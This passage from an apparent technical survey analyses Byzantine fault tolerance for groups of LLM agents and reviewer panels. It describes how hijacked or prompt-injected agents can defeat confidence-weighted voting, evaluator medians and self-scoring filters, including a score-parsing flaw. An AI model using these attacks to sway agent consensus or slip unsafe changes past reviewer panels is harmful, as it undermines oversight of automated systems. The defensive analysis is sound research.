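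Putting the protocol in code also limits what prompt injection can do. If the model outputs only a verdict and the surrounding program sends the same signed vote to everyone, a planted comment can change the verdict but can't make the agent equivocate. This protection fails if the model has a tool that can read the signing key, send messages directly or edit the program.

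## Combining agents' answers when some agents lie

When agents discuss a question before answering, one liar can change what the others believe. A designer can instead use a rule to combine the agents' answers. Suppose seven agents search the company's code to count the services that write to the column, and the correct answer is four. A majority vote fails if four agents are hijacked, and there may be no majority if honest agents miscount in different ways. Three published methods therefore score each answer instead of only counting its supporters. They differ in who assigns the score, which determines how a liar can manipulate it.

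### Agents that rate their own answers

In CP-WBFT, the agent that gives an answer also supplies its score, a confidence between 0 and 1. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, combine the answers in two stages:

1. Each agent compares its confidence with its neighbours' and adopts the answer of a neighbour that is more confident.
2. For each remaining answer, the method averages the confidence of the agents that support it. The answer with the highest average wins, and the number of supporters only breaks ties.

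In the prompt version, the model outputs its confidence along with its answer. In the hidden-state version, the confidence comes from a classifier that uses the model's internal activations to estimate whether the answer is correct. Zheng and colleagues trained this classifier on answers already marked right or wrong.

With the hidden-state version, a group of seven agents, six of them labelled Byzantine, correctly answered all ten maths problems and all ten safety questions. A group of 15 with 14 labelled Byzantine did equally well. The prompt version was right on 90% to 100% of the maths problems but only 20% to 40% of the safety questions. Zheng and colleagues describe the six-of-seven setting as "extreme Byzantine conditions" in their abstract, published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026.

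### Why this does not contradict the 3f + 1 limit

No agent in these tests lied. The six "Byzantine" agents followed the protocol but ran a weaker model than the honest agent (Llama 3 instead of Llama 3.1, or GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of GPT-4o mini). Under the theory, they are non-faulty agents that make semantic errors, so there were no Byzantine faults. When all seven agents were linked, the hidden-state version raised their accuracy from 14.3% to 100%. All six "Byzantine" agents therefore adopted the right answer, whereas a real attacker would have kept the wrong one.

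The task also differs from the one behind the 3f + 1 limit, which applies when an agent can rely only on its own proposal and other agents' messages, any of which may be false. Honest confidence scores provide extra evidence about which answer is right. When only one agent is non-faulty, agreement holds automatically, and that agent can satisfy validity by keeping its own proposal. Consensus is hard because a protocol that tolerates up to six faults must also work when there are fewer faults and several non-faulty agents have to choose the same answer.

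Finally, the theorem requires success against every possible behaviour, whereas Zheng and colleagues measured success on ten questions per subject, chosen because the stronger model did well on them and the weaker one badly. In the hidden-state tests, initial accuracy was exactly one seventh in every network, which fits one agent that was always right and six that were always wrong. The method only had to recognise the one right answer. On a broader set of maths problems, the classifier scored a right answer above a wrong one in about 91% of pairs, so it would sometimes pick the wrong answer. In the prompt tests, the weaker agents often gave the right answer, and must have done so at least 65% of the time where initial accuracy was 70%.

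An attacker that knows the rule can defeat the prompt version by claiming a confidence of 1.0. Suppose three agents report four services with confidence 0.9, and a hijacked agent reports none with confidence 1.0. All three switch to the false answer in the first stage. Lee, Yun and colleagues added one such liar to six honest agents and asked 30 commonsense questions in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026). Average accuracy under CP-WBFT fell from 69.0% to 14.3%.

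The hidden-state version is harder to fool, but only if a trusted operator runs the classifier on every agent's model, because an agent that reports its own classifier result can invent it. Zheng and colleagues trained the classifier on unintentional mistakes, so their results don't show whether it detects a model that gives a false answer because of injected instructions.

### A panel of evaluators

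DecentLLMs takes the scoring away from the agents that answer. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, divide the agents into workers and evaluators:

1. Each worker sends its answer to every evaluator.
2. Each evaluator's model gives every answer five scores from 0 to 20, for faults such as invented facts or bad logic. Higher scores are better.
3. The evaluators exchange their scores by reliable broadcast, so all honest evaluators hold the same lists.
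4. For each answer, every evaluator computes the geometric median of the lists, then selects the answer with the highest combined score.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to a set of points. For single numbers, it is the ordinary median. The more extreme a false score is, the further it moves an average. But each point pulls on the geometric median equally hard, however far away it is, so a minority of false scores cannot move it arbitrarily far.

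Jo and Park assume that messages meet a known deadline, agents sign them, and a majority in each group is honest. As the section on signatures explained, 2f + 1 agents are enough for a vote under these conditions, so DecentLLMs doesn't exceed the known limits. But it removes the delay that a series of faulty leaders can cause. In simulations, it took about 221 seconds regardless of how many agents were faulty, while the delay of two leader-based designs rose almost linearly with the number of faulty leaders.

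DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 difficult multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 64 and 50 for two kinds of leader-based voting. Jo and Park estimated the leader-based scores by assuming that the leader would propose an answer about a third or halfway down the ranking, instead of running those systems, so the figures mainly show that highly ranked answers are more often correct. The evaluators were also much stronger models than the workers, and Jo and Park do not report how well one evaluator would have done answering the questions itself.

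Jo and Park tested resistance to lies on one question. They started with eight honest evaluators and added lying ones that gave a lying worker's answer 100 points and every other answer zero. The group chose a correct answer with up to six lying evaluators but the false one with seven. Jo and Park explain that seven exceeds the method's limit, but eight of the 15 evaluators were still honest, so an honest majority is not enough. As the liars approach half of the group, they can shift the geometric median by many times the spread of the honest scores. With seven liars, the ordinary median of the total scores would still have favoured the best correct answer, by 66 to 39.

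The false answer in this test was easy to spot because Jo and Park made it by inserting advertisements and changing numbers at random. The honest evaluators gave it at most 39 points. An honest worker's wrong answer to the same question got a combined score of 83.0, against 88.2 for the winner. A lying worker could submit something equally plausible. The table uses the published total scores to show what would happen if lying evaluators gave the honest worker's wrong answer 100 points and all others zero. It uses ordinary medians, so the geometric median of the five separate scores might give a somewhat different result.

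| Lying evaluators added to eight honest ones | Best correct answer | Plausible wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 83.5 |
| 1 | 84 | 85 |
| 2 | 83.5 | 90 |

If the answer is plausible, one lying evaluator in nine would be enough for an attack to succeed. Jo and Park acknowledge that large differences between honest evaluators' scores make such attacks possible, and suggest that evaluators debate to reduce those differences. Debate would also give the liars a chance to persuade the others.

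### Receivers that score for themselves

In Self-Anchored Consensus, each agent relies only on scores that it assigned itself. A neighbour can't raise its standing by claiming to be confident, and no other evaluator's score counts. After giving a first answer, each agent repeats four steps for a fixed number of rounds:

1. It sends its current answer to its neighbours.
2. Its model scores its own answer and each neighbour's from 0 to 1.
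3. Among the neighbours whose answers scored below its own, it drops the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. Its model revises its answer after reading the remaining ones with their scores. The prompt tells it to prefer high scores but allows it to keep its own answer.

F is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that a reliable agent may have. Lee and colleagues count towards F both liars and weak agents that give wrong answers. The filter removes answers only from the low end, unlike a trimming filter on numbers.

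If a small group of agents has few links to the rest, the filter might remove everything the group receives from outside. Lee and colleagues therefore require the network to be (F + 1)-robust. A network is r-robust if, in any two non-empty groups of agents that don't overlap, at least one agent has at least r neighbours outside its own group. When seven agents are all linked to one another, the smaller of any two such groups has at most three members, so each member has at least four neighbours outside the group. The network is therefore 4-robust, which allows F = 3.

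Agents can have many links and still fail to agree. Suppose eight agents form two groups of four, and each agent is linked to everyone in its own group and to one agent in the other. Each agent has four neighbours but only one outside its group, so the network isn't 2-robust. Even with F = 1, every agent might discard the answer from its only outside neighbour, and the groups could keep different answers forever.

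The commonsense test in which CP-WBFT fell to 14.3% used seven fully linked agents, of which four were strong (GPT-5), two were weak (GPT-4o) and one was the liar. Self-Anchored Consensus started and ended the same test at 69.5%. These averages include the liar, which was never right, so the highest possible score was 85.7%. The next table shows how the honest agents' accuracy changed in this test and in four maths tests that used other models, again with seven fully linked agents.

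| Questions | Liars | Strong agents, CP-WBFT | Strong agents, Self-Anchored Consensus | Weak agents, Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 1 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% | 77% → 80% |
| MATH, 100 problems | 1 | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% | 26% → 34% |
| MATH-500 | 1 | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% | 42% → 55% |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% | 67% → 72% |
| HMMT-25 | 3 | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% | none present |

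Self-Anchored Consensus was far better than CP-WBFT at limiting the damage from lying agents, and it improved the weak agents' answers. But in four of the five tests, the strong agents would have done slightly better by ignoring every message. Lee and colleagues don't compare the method with a plain majority vote on the first answers, which a single liar among seven agents can swing only when the vote is close. That vote would take seven model calls per question, compared with 91 for six rounds of Self-Anchored Consensus.

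The result on commonsense questions also depends on when the agents stopped. After five rounds, the strong agents were at 70.0%, which puts the overall average at about 62%. The strong agents then recovered in the sixth round.

### What the proofs guarantee

Lee and colleagues prove two properties of the filter. The first is that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest score it gave to any reliable agent's answer. If a liar's answer scored lower than every reliable one and still survived, the filter must have dropped F others with scores at least as low. The agent would then have more than F Byzantine neighbours, which the assumption excludes.

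This property only compares scores, so it doesn't show that an answer is correct. Suppose F = 1 and agent A, which has correctly counted four services that write to the column, scores its own answer 0.7. It scores B's correct but poorly explained answer 0.4 and C's answer 0.8. A hijacked agent claims that no service writes to the column, arguing that all four matches in the code are unused test files, and A scores this answer 0.95. The filter drops B's answer and keeps the lie, which A's prompt lists first. The property still holds because the lie scored higher than B's answer.

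The second property is that, after each agent discards up to F neighbours, information from at least one agent can still reach all the others. Lee and colleagues conclude that the reliable agents remain connected to one another, but this doesn't follow, because the agent whose information reaches everyone may be a liar. In their test with three liars, each reliable agent has three reliable neighbours and three lying ones. If the liars' answers score higher, the filter with F = 3 can remove all the reliable neighbours and keep all the liars.

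Neither property guarantees that the agents end with the same answer or a correct one. The method depends on the receiver scoring answers reliably, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Their liars only sent old answers to unrelated questions, which a competent model can easily reject. An attacker that knows the rule would instead write a convincing false answer or include instructions to the scorer, and the persuasion experiments by Huang and colleagues suggest that this could work. The scorer would also accept a wrong answer if it shared the liar's error.

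The code that reads the scores is another weak point. It takes the first number in the scorer's reply and reduces anything above 1 to 1. If the scorer writes "12 is wrong, so 0.0", the code records a perfect score.

### Answers that can be checked

A language model's score is an opinion about an answer. If the receiver can instead check the answer directly, it can tolerate a majority of liars. Suppose the agents report the file and line where each service writes to the column. If one honest agent finds a fourth service, the receiver can open the file and confirm it, even if the other six agents deny that the service exists.

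The opposite claim, that no service writes to the column, is harder to check because it requires reading all the code. A cautious designer can therefore let a single confirmed finding block the database change. Hijacked agents then can't hide a danger that one honest agent has found, though they can still keep quiet about dangers that every honest agent missed.

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, show why a group needs an outside check when fewer than half of its members are reliable. In their setting, people rate the quality of many items. Dishonest raters can behave exactly like reliable ones but with the items swapped, so that bad items get the ratings of good ones. No calculation based only on the ratings can tell the two groups apart. But if 20 of 100 raters are reliable and broadly agree, there can be at most five separate groups of that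 size, and a manager can rate a few random items to see which group matches. The manager doesn't need to rate more items as the number of raters grows, and the method works even if the dishonest raters collude. However, the reliable raters must make their errors independently.

A trusted data source can take the manager's place. In *Distributed Download from an External Data Source in Faulty Majority Settings* (Augustine, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024), agents need to learn a long list. Each agent can look up individual entries, but each lookup uses resources. The usual limits of one third and one half don't apply, because liars can't control access to the data. In the extreme case, an honest agent reads the whole list and ignores everyone else.

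Cooperation reduces the number of look-ups an agent needs. If an agent has received five versions of the list and knows that one is correct, it can find an entry where two versions differ, look it up, and discard every version that has it wrong. Each look-up removes at least one version, so four look-ups are enough to identify the correct list.

These savings depend on message deadlines. *Distributed Download from an External Data Source in Asynchronous Faulty Settings* (2025) proves that when messages have no deadline and half or more of the agents may be Byzantine, every deterministic protocol can force an honest agent to look up every entry itself. The agent may have heard only from liars by the time it must decide, so it can't assume any version it has received is correct.

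Long computations can be checked in a similar way. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for a client that pays several companies to run the same machine-learning program. The method needs only one company to be honest, whereas a majority vote needs most of them to be. If two companies return different results, a referee compares short fingerprints of their intermediate results to find the first operation on which they differ. It then repeats that operation and rejects whichever result is wrong. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), an earlier protocol of this kind is already in commercial use.

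The method fails if every company lies. If their false results match, no dispute arises, and if they differ, one of them survives the dispute. Honest companies must also get bit-for-bit identical results, but different processors may round numbers differently. Arun and colleagues wrote software that makes every processor perform operations in the same order, which made a small Llama model about 60% slower. For AI agents, such a check can prove that a company ran the agreed model on the agreed prompt, but not that the model's judgement was right.

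A check that sometimes accepts wrong answers is more likely to let one through as the number of attempts grows. If it has a 1% chance of accepting each wrong answer, independently of the others, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 wrong answers will pass. An attacker that can run the check privately may do better by searching for a wrong answer that passes and submitting only that one.

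Even with a perfect check, several agents may choose different answers. A single user can accept the first answer that passes. But if seven agents must all run the same migration script and two scripts pass the test, the agents still need consensus to choose one, and the usual limit on the number of Byzantine agents applies.

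## Counting faults when agents share a model or a source

Every limit so far takes f as given, but the designer has to choose it. Setting f = 2 for seven agents means predicting that no more than two will be faulty at once. If five of the seven run the same model, or all seven read the same out-of-date list of services, a single mistake can make more than two fail together. This is called a common-cause fault.

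The theorems allow failures to be correlated. One attacker may control all f faulty agents and coordinate their lies, as in the earlier examples with two hijacked agents. Yet people often criticize the theorems for ignoring correlated failures. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026), for example, states that classical Byzantine fault tolerance assumes independent failures, while *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) correctly notes that Byzantine members may collude. Castro and Liskov did list independent failures among their assumptions for PBFT, but the protocol's safety depends only on how many agents are faulty. Designers rely on independence when they argue that more than f failures are too unlikely to plan for.

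An agent that makes a semantic error is still non-faulty in theory, but a designer who wants the group to reject harmful changes has to count it towards f. With seven agents, the usual validity rule protects against two wrong approvals, but three can be enough to pass a harmful change in the PBFT vote.

### Seven agents that each err 5% of the time

Suppose each of the seven agents wrongly approves 5% of the harmful changes it reviews. If their errors are independent, the probabilities for one harmful change are:

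- No agent errs: 0.95⁷ = 69.83%.
- Exactly one errs: 7 × 0.05 × 0.95⁶ = 25.73%.
- Exactly two err, which can happen in 21 ways: 21 × 0.05² × 0.95⁵ = 4.06%.

Three or more err in the remaining 0.38% of cases, or about one harmful change in 266.

Now suppose a common cause, such as a misleading entry in shared documentation, makes all seven agents err on 2% of harmful changes. To keep each agent's overall error rate at 5%, its rate on the other 98% must be 0.03/0.98 = 3.06%. The same calculation with 3.06% gives three or more errors in 0.09% of those cases. Overall, three or more agents err on 2% + 98% × 0.09% = 2.09% of harmful changes, or about one in 48. Each agent is as accurate as before, so testing the agents one at a time would not reveal the difference.

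Adding agents helps only against the independent errors:

| Agents | f | More than f err, independent errors | More than f err, with the common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.40% | 2.53% |
| 7 | 2 | 0.38% | 2.09% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.10% | 2.02% |
| 13 | 4 | 0.03% | 2.00% |

The last column can never fall below 2%. More generally, He and Yu prove that if copies of one model can form a quorum by themselves, the group approves harmful changes at least as often as something misleads all the copies at once.

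### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voter picks the majority output. The method relies on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption with 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from one specification. Each program decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile.

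In a million random tests, six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed together. Knight and Leveson, quoted by the embedded systems writer Ganssle, rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. They had suspected that people make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem, even when they work separately. When they asked the programmers which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

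Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed it.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used the original specification, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the entry test. In a million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the joint failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, and the same bugs appeared across languages and agents.

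Voting still reduced failures about threefold, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. But if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, a group of three would have failed only about 0.3 times per million tests on average, a reduction of more than a thousandfold.

Testing can rarely show that failures are independent enough, though it can show that they are dependent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that aircraft need. For example, if two programs each fail once in 10,000 runs and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in 100 million runs. Confirming with 95% confidence that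 joint failures are no more frequent than that would take about 300 million runs without a joint failure.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Language models share a specification and overlapping training data, and many descend from the same base model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The rate was higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also substantially higher for more accurate models, so replacing weak reviewers with strong ones may reduce the number of errors but increase the share of errors that the whole group has in common.

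A wrong answer is most dangerous when other agents choose it too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. When agents can only approve or reject, any two that are wrong about the same proposal have cast the same vote.

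Researchers often summarise shared errors as an effective number of independent voters. If k voters have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is 0 if errors are unrelated and 1 if the voters always err together. As k grows, the result approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied this to nine language models used to judge answers, and found that all nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten open-weight judges. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The first two studies calculated the effective numbers for their own groups, and the other values in the table come from the formula.

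| Group | Average error correlation | Worth in independent voters | Maximum for a group of any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine judges | 0.391 | 2.18 | 2.6 |
| Ten open-weight judges | 0.206 | 3.51 | 4.9 |
| Three forecasters | 0.771 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites earlier research for its typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for error correlation between human forecasters. Part of any such correlation comes from the events being forecast, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

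The seven agents with the 2% common cause have an error correlation of 0.39, almost the same as that of the nine judges, so that example was not extreme by this measure. However, the correlation does not determine how often a quorum fails. Two groups can have the same error rates and pairwise correlations but very different chances of a large joint failure, as He and Yu point out.

Suppose that in a second group of seven agents, four chosen at random err together on 7.3% of harmful changes, one errs alone on another 5.7%, and none err on the rest. As in the first group, each agent errs 5% of the time and the correlation is 0.39. If approval takes five votes, the first group passes about 2% of harmful changes, while the second passes none because at most four of its agents err at once. A designer therefore has to measure how many agents approve the same harmful change, rather than rely on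 an average over pairs.

### Counting fault sets instead of agents

A single number f treats every set of f agents as equally likely to fail. If agents share models, the designer can instead list the sets of agents that might be faulty at the same time. *Complete Characterization of Adversaries Tolerable in Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Hirt and Maurer, 1997) took this approach, and its result implies that, without signatures, agreement is possible if and only if no three of the listed sets together include every agent. *Efficient Byzantine Agreement Secure Against General Adversaries* (Fitzi and Maurer, 1998) gave the first protocol for this setting whose communication stays manageable as the group grows.

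The usual requirement of 3f + 1 agents is a special case of the rule that no three fault sets may together cover every agent. If any f agents may be faulty, three fault sets can cover at most 3f agents, so a group of 3f + 1 always has at least one agent outside them.

The earlier three-machine proof also applies here. If three possible fault sets covered the group, the agents could be divided among three machines so that each machine ran agents from only one set. A protocol that tolerated each of these sets would then tolerate the failure of any one machine, which the ring argument rules out.

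When no three possible fault sets cover the whole group, any two quorums share at least one non-faulty agent. An agent waits for votes from a quorum, which is everyone outside one possible fault set. Suppose one quorum leaves out set A and another leaves out set B. If every agent that belongs to both quorums were faulty, those agents would all be in some possible fault set C, and A, B and C would cover the group, which contradicts the condition.

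Suppose that any one model family may fail as a whole, where a family is all the agents that run the same model or close relatives of it. Each family is then a fault set. If three fault sets cover the whole group, no protocol can guarantee agreement unless all messages are signed and meet a firm deadline. Three families are therefore too few, even with 300 agents, while four are enough even with one agent each. When all messages are signed and meet a firm deadline, a vote requires only that no two fault sets cover the group, so three families are enough.

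The families don't have to be the same size. If four of seven agents run one model and the other three each run a different one, the group can tolerate the failure of all four agents that share a model, which is more than half of its members. A quorum must then include every agent from three of the four families. A protocol that accepts any five agents as a quorum would be unsafe, because the family of four could form one with just one other agent. With four equal families, an ordinary protocol works if f is set to the size of one family.

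A designer may also want to tolerate a failed family and one hijacked agent at the same time. Three such fault sets can cover three whole families and three more agents, so at least four agents must be outside any three families.

| Model families | Smallest group | How to divide it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | Four agents per family |
| 5 | 10 | Two agents per family |
| 6 | 10 | Two agents in four families, one in the other two |
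| 7 | 7 | One agent per family |

Shared data can undo this planning. Suppose agents A, B, C and D run four different models, but A and B read the same service catalogue. If that catalogue is wrong, A and B fail together. The three fault sets {A, B}, {C} and {D} then cover the group, so four model families are no longer enough. If something can mislead every agent at once, as with the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, no list of fault sets helps, and the group needs a check that doesn't depend on the agents' judgement.

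### Separate budgets for wrong approvals and unusable votes

Counting every semantic error as a Byzantine fault is safe but expensive, because an agent that misjudges a change still sends everyone the same vote. In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu keep f for Byzantine agents and add two budgets for the others:

- **Wrong approvals, e:** the largest number of other agents that approve the same harmful change.
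- **Unusable votes, u:** the largest number of other agents that fail to support a good change, because they wrongly reject it, abstain, answer too late or return something the code can't use.

Both budgets are statistical. The designer chooses a small probability for each, and the actual number may exceed the budget with at most that probability. For a group of n agents, the quorum q must satisfy three conditions:

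1. q > f + e, so that Byzantine agents and mistaken ones together cannot approve a harmful change.
2. q > (n + f)/2, so that two conflicting decisions cannot both get a quorum.
3. q ≤ n − f − u, so that a good change can still pass if the Byzantine agents withhold their votes.

The second condition is the usual quorum arithmetic and doesn't include e, because a mistaken agent never votes for two conflicting decisions. The first two conditions set the minimum quorum size, and the third sets the maximum. The first two rows of the table show two hypothetical groups of seven from He and Yu. The last two rows apply the same conditions to the usual example with f = 2.

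| Seven agents | f | e | u | Smallest q | Largest q | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven copies of one model | 1 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 | No |
| Three model families | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | Yes, q = 5 |
| Two Byzantine agents, no unusable votes | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 | Yes, q = 5 |
| Two Byzantine agents, one unusable vote | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | No |

The copies fail because a safe quorum needs more than six votes, but at most four votes are certain for a good change. The mixed group has exactly one workable quorum. Counting both mistaken agents as Byzantine would raise f to 3, and the group would then need ten members.

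The last row shows that with seven agents and f = 2, one careful reviewer that wrongly rejects a good change is enough to let the two hijacked agents block it. Tolerating that reviewer's mistake as well requires nine agents and a quorum of six.

The condition on fault sets treats a failed model family as fully Byzantine. This approach instead assumes that a mistaken agent still follows the protocol, which is why the three-family group can work here. If an attacker can use the shared weakness to control a whole family, the agents in that family count toward f.

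The budgets are the hardest part to measure. He and Yu propose testing each group on changes whose correct verdict is known, and using cautious upper estimates. If a group stays within e on all 500 harmful test changes, the true rate of exceeding e could still be about 0.6%. That figure applies only to changes like those in the test, and an attacker can choose unusual ones. He and Yu also suggest that results expire after 30 days, or immediately if a model, tool or data source changes.

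He and Yu prove that evidence from outside the vote is always necessary. Seven valid signatures look the same whether the agents are right or wrong, so a rule that only counts votes cannot distinguish the two cases. The rule also needs a trusted check, independent evidence, or a measured limit on joint errors.

### Reviewers that read the same source

In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, a September 2026 sequel, He and Yu turn from shared models to shared evidence. They trace which sources each reviewer relied on and find the smallest number of separate faults that could affect enough reviewers to approve a change. They call this number the structural epistemic cut. If three of five reviewers read the same stale monitoring data and three approvals are enough, the cut is one.

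Suppose five of seven agents must approve the database change. Three agents search an index of the company's code, two read a log of database queries, and two read the documentation. An error in the index affects only three agents, but errors in both the index and the log affect five, so the cut is two. If all three sources come from the same nightly snapshot, an error in the snapshot can affect all seven agents, so the cut is one.

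He and Yu prove that adding reviewers without raising the number of approvals required can never increase the cut. It can lower it. For example, if two more agents join and both read the code index, five agents depend on that index, and the cut falls to one. Learning about another shared source can't increase the cut either, so a cut calculated from incomplete records may be too high.

The cut counts causes without weighting them by likelihood. A group that depends on two unreliable sources may fail more often than one that depends on a single reliable source. A high cut also doesn't protect against separate mistakes that happen to coincide.

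He and Yu simulated a system in which two of three reviewers had to approve a change. The table shows how often the reviewers approved an unsafe change when one source was wrong.

| Reviewers | One shared source | Separate sources |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 97.3% | 6.7% |
| Three different models | 96.8% | 6.7% |

Using different models barely changed the results, but the simulation was built to give that outcome. Its reviewers were random draws with chosen error rates, not language models, and this comparison left out faults that affect a whole model family. The table shows only that the program follows its assumptions, not that separate sources matter more than separate models in practice.

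To test real language models, He and Yu prepared 120 tasks with three evidence packages each, but they had not yet run the models on these tasks when they published the paper. In one task, an agent proposes deleting a copy of a database. One monitoring service falsely reports no active queries, while two other sources show that the copy is in use.

### A trial with language models

*Semantic Quorum Assurance*, *The Honest Quorum Problem* and *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* are preprints from one research programme at OpenKedge. Only the first reports results from language models. It describes a panel of AI reviewers with different models and roles, such as security auditor and database administrator. A separate program carries out a change only after checking the reviewers' signed votes. Riskier changes go to larger panels, where some reviewers can veto the change.

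He and Yu wrote 500 scenarios from templates, about a fifth of them based on public incidents, and kept 400 for the final test. They ran each of the 120 clearly unsafe scenarios five times.

| Reviewers | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that proposed the change | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel with one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Full mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| Panel without the diversity rules | 6.9% | 4.0% |

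The panel with one model did no better than a single agent, as one would expect if its members make the same mistakes. But its members all ran a small, fast model, while the mixed panel could also use two of the most capable models available, so some of the improvement may come from better reviewers rather than more varied ones. The comparison with the last row is more informative because He and Yu changed only the diversity rules, though those rules cover roles as well as models.

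The 0.3% figure amounts to about two approvals in 600 runs. He and Yu created both the scenarios and the correct verdicts, so the rate may be higher for real changes. They also used only 100 scenarios, 30 of them unsafe, to estimate how often reviewers fail together. A panel that never failed jointly on those 30 could still do so on nearly 10% of unsafe changes in general.

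## Masking faulty agents or detecting them

A designer can mask faulty agents or detect them. Masking, which PBFT uses, keeps the group's output correct without identifying the faulty agents. Detection lets a fault take effect, then identifies an agent responsible so that the others can repair or exclude it.

Masking takes effect before anything goes wrong. If two agents out of seven are hijacked, the other five still reach a correct decision. Masking doesn't require agents to accuse each other, so an honest agent that answers late or holds an unpopular view doesn't risk expulsion. However, tolerating f faulty agents takes 3f + 1 agents, and most of them must do the work before the group can answer. The limit is also fixed, and there is no warning as the group approaches it. Two hijacked agents out of seven can go unnoticed for months, and none of the guarantees hold once an attacker takes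 over a third agent.

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, in *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, argue that detection needs only f + 1 agents, or three for f = 2, because one honest agent is enough to notice a fault. One agent can do a job and answer immediately, while the others check it later when they are less busy. Detection also works when most of the group is faulty. But it happens only after the harm is done, and Haeberlen and colleagues accept that it is not enough when a fault destroys every copy of a document. The same is true when an agent drops a database column that has no backup.

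They also count deterrence as an advantage, since members that expect exposure have a reason to behave. This argument is weak when the members are AI agents, because an attacker loses little if the others expose a hijacked agent. Deterrence therefore works mainly on the people and companies that run the agents.

### Which faults leave proof

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, describe a detector that works with any deterministic program:

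1. Each agent logs every message it sends or receives. Each log entry has a hash that also covers all earlier entries, and the agent attaches its latest hash, signed, to every message.
2. Receivers pass these signed hashes to the sender's witnesses, a few other agents that check it. If an agent keeps one log for B and another for C, it has signed hashes that no single log can match.
3. The witnesses replay the logged inputs through a trusted copy of the agent's program. If the program would have sent something different, the signed log proves the fault to anyone who repeats the replay.
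4. If an agent doesn't acknowledge a message or hand over its log, the others suspect it until it does.

With f = 2, two witnesses per agent are enough, because a hijacked agent has at most one hijacked witness.

As in Clement and colleagues' conversion, the replay can cover only the code around a language model. The model's answer has to be logged as an outside input, because the model might answer differently during replay and an honest agent would then be judged faulty. Haeberlen and colleagues compare this kind of input to a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. The station's log correctly records its report, and only other stations or a satellite image could reveal the mistake.

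Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, in *The Fault Detection Problem*, divide all faults into four classes and prove that, without message deadlines, a detector can detect only two of them. The detectable classes are commission faults, in which an agent sends something no correct agent would have sent, and omission faults, in which an agent fails to send something it should have. The other two are non-observable faults, in which the honest agents see nothing inconsistent, and ambiguous faults, in which they can tell that something is wrong but can't narrow it down to the agents under suspicion.

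For example, agents F and H are each supposed to send D a number from 1 to 10, and D is supposed to send the sum to K. If K receives 23, at least one of the three is faulty, but K can't tell which. A designer can remove this ambiguity by requiring F and H to sign their numbers and D to attach both to the sum. K can then see whether either number is out of range or D added them wrongly.

In *Crime and Punishment in Distributed Byzantine Decision Tasks*, Civit, Gilbert and colleagues show that when messages have no firm deadline, only a commission fault can justify a permanent accusation. The proof is a set of messages from one agent that a correct agent would never send together. Suspicion of an omission can always prove groundless, because the missing message may still arrive. Detecting omissions also takes more messages. In Haeberlen and Kuznetsov's worst case with f = 2, it takes ten messages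 for each message of the original protocol, compared with four for commission faults.

| What the hijacked agent does | What the honest agents can establish |
|---|---|
| Signs "approve" for B and "reject" for C | Proof, once B and C compare messages |
| Announces a result that doesn't follow from the votes in its log | Proof, by replaying its code |
| Sends nothing to anyone | Suspicion |
| Sends its votes to everyone except B and C | Complaints from B and C, which may be false |
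| Sends everyone the same plausible but wrong verdict | Nothing |

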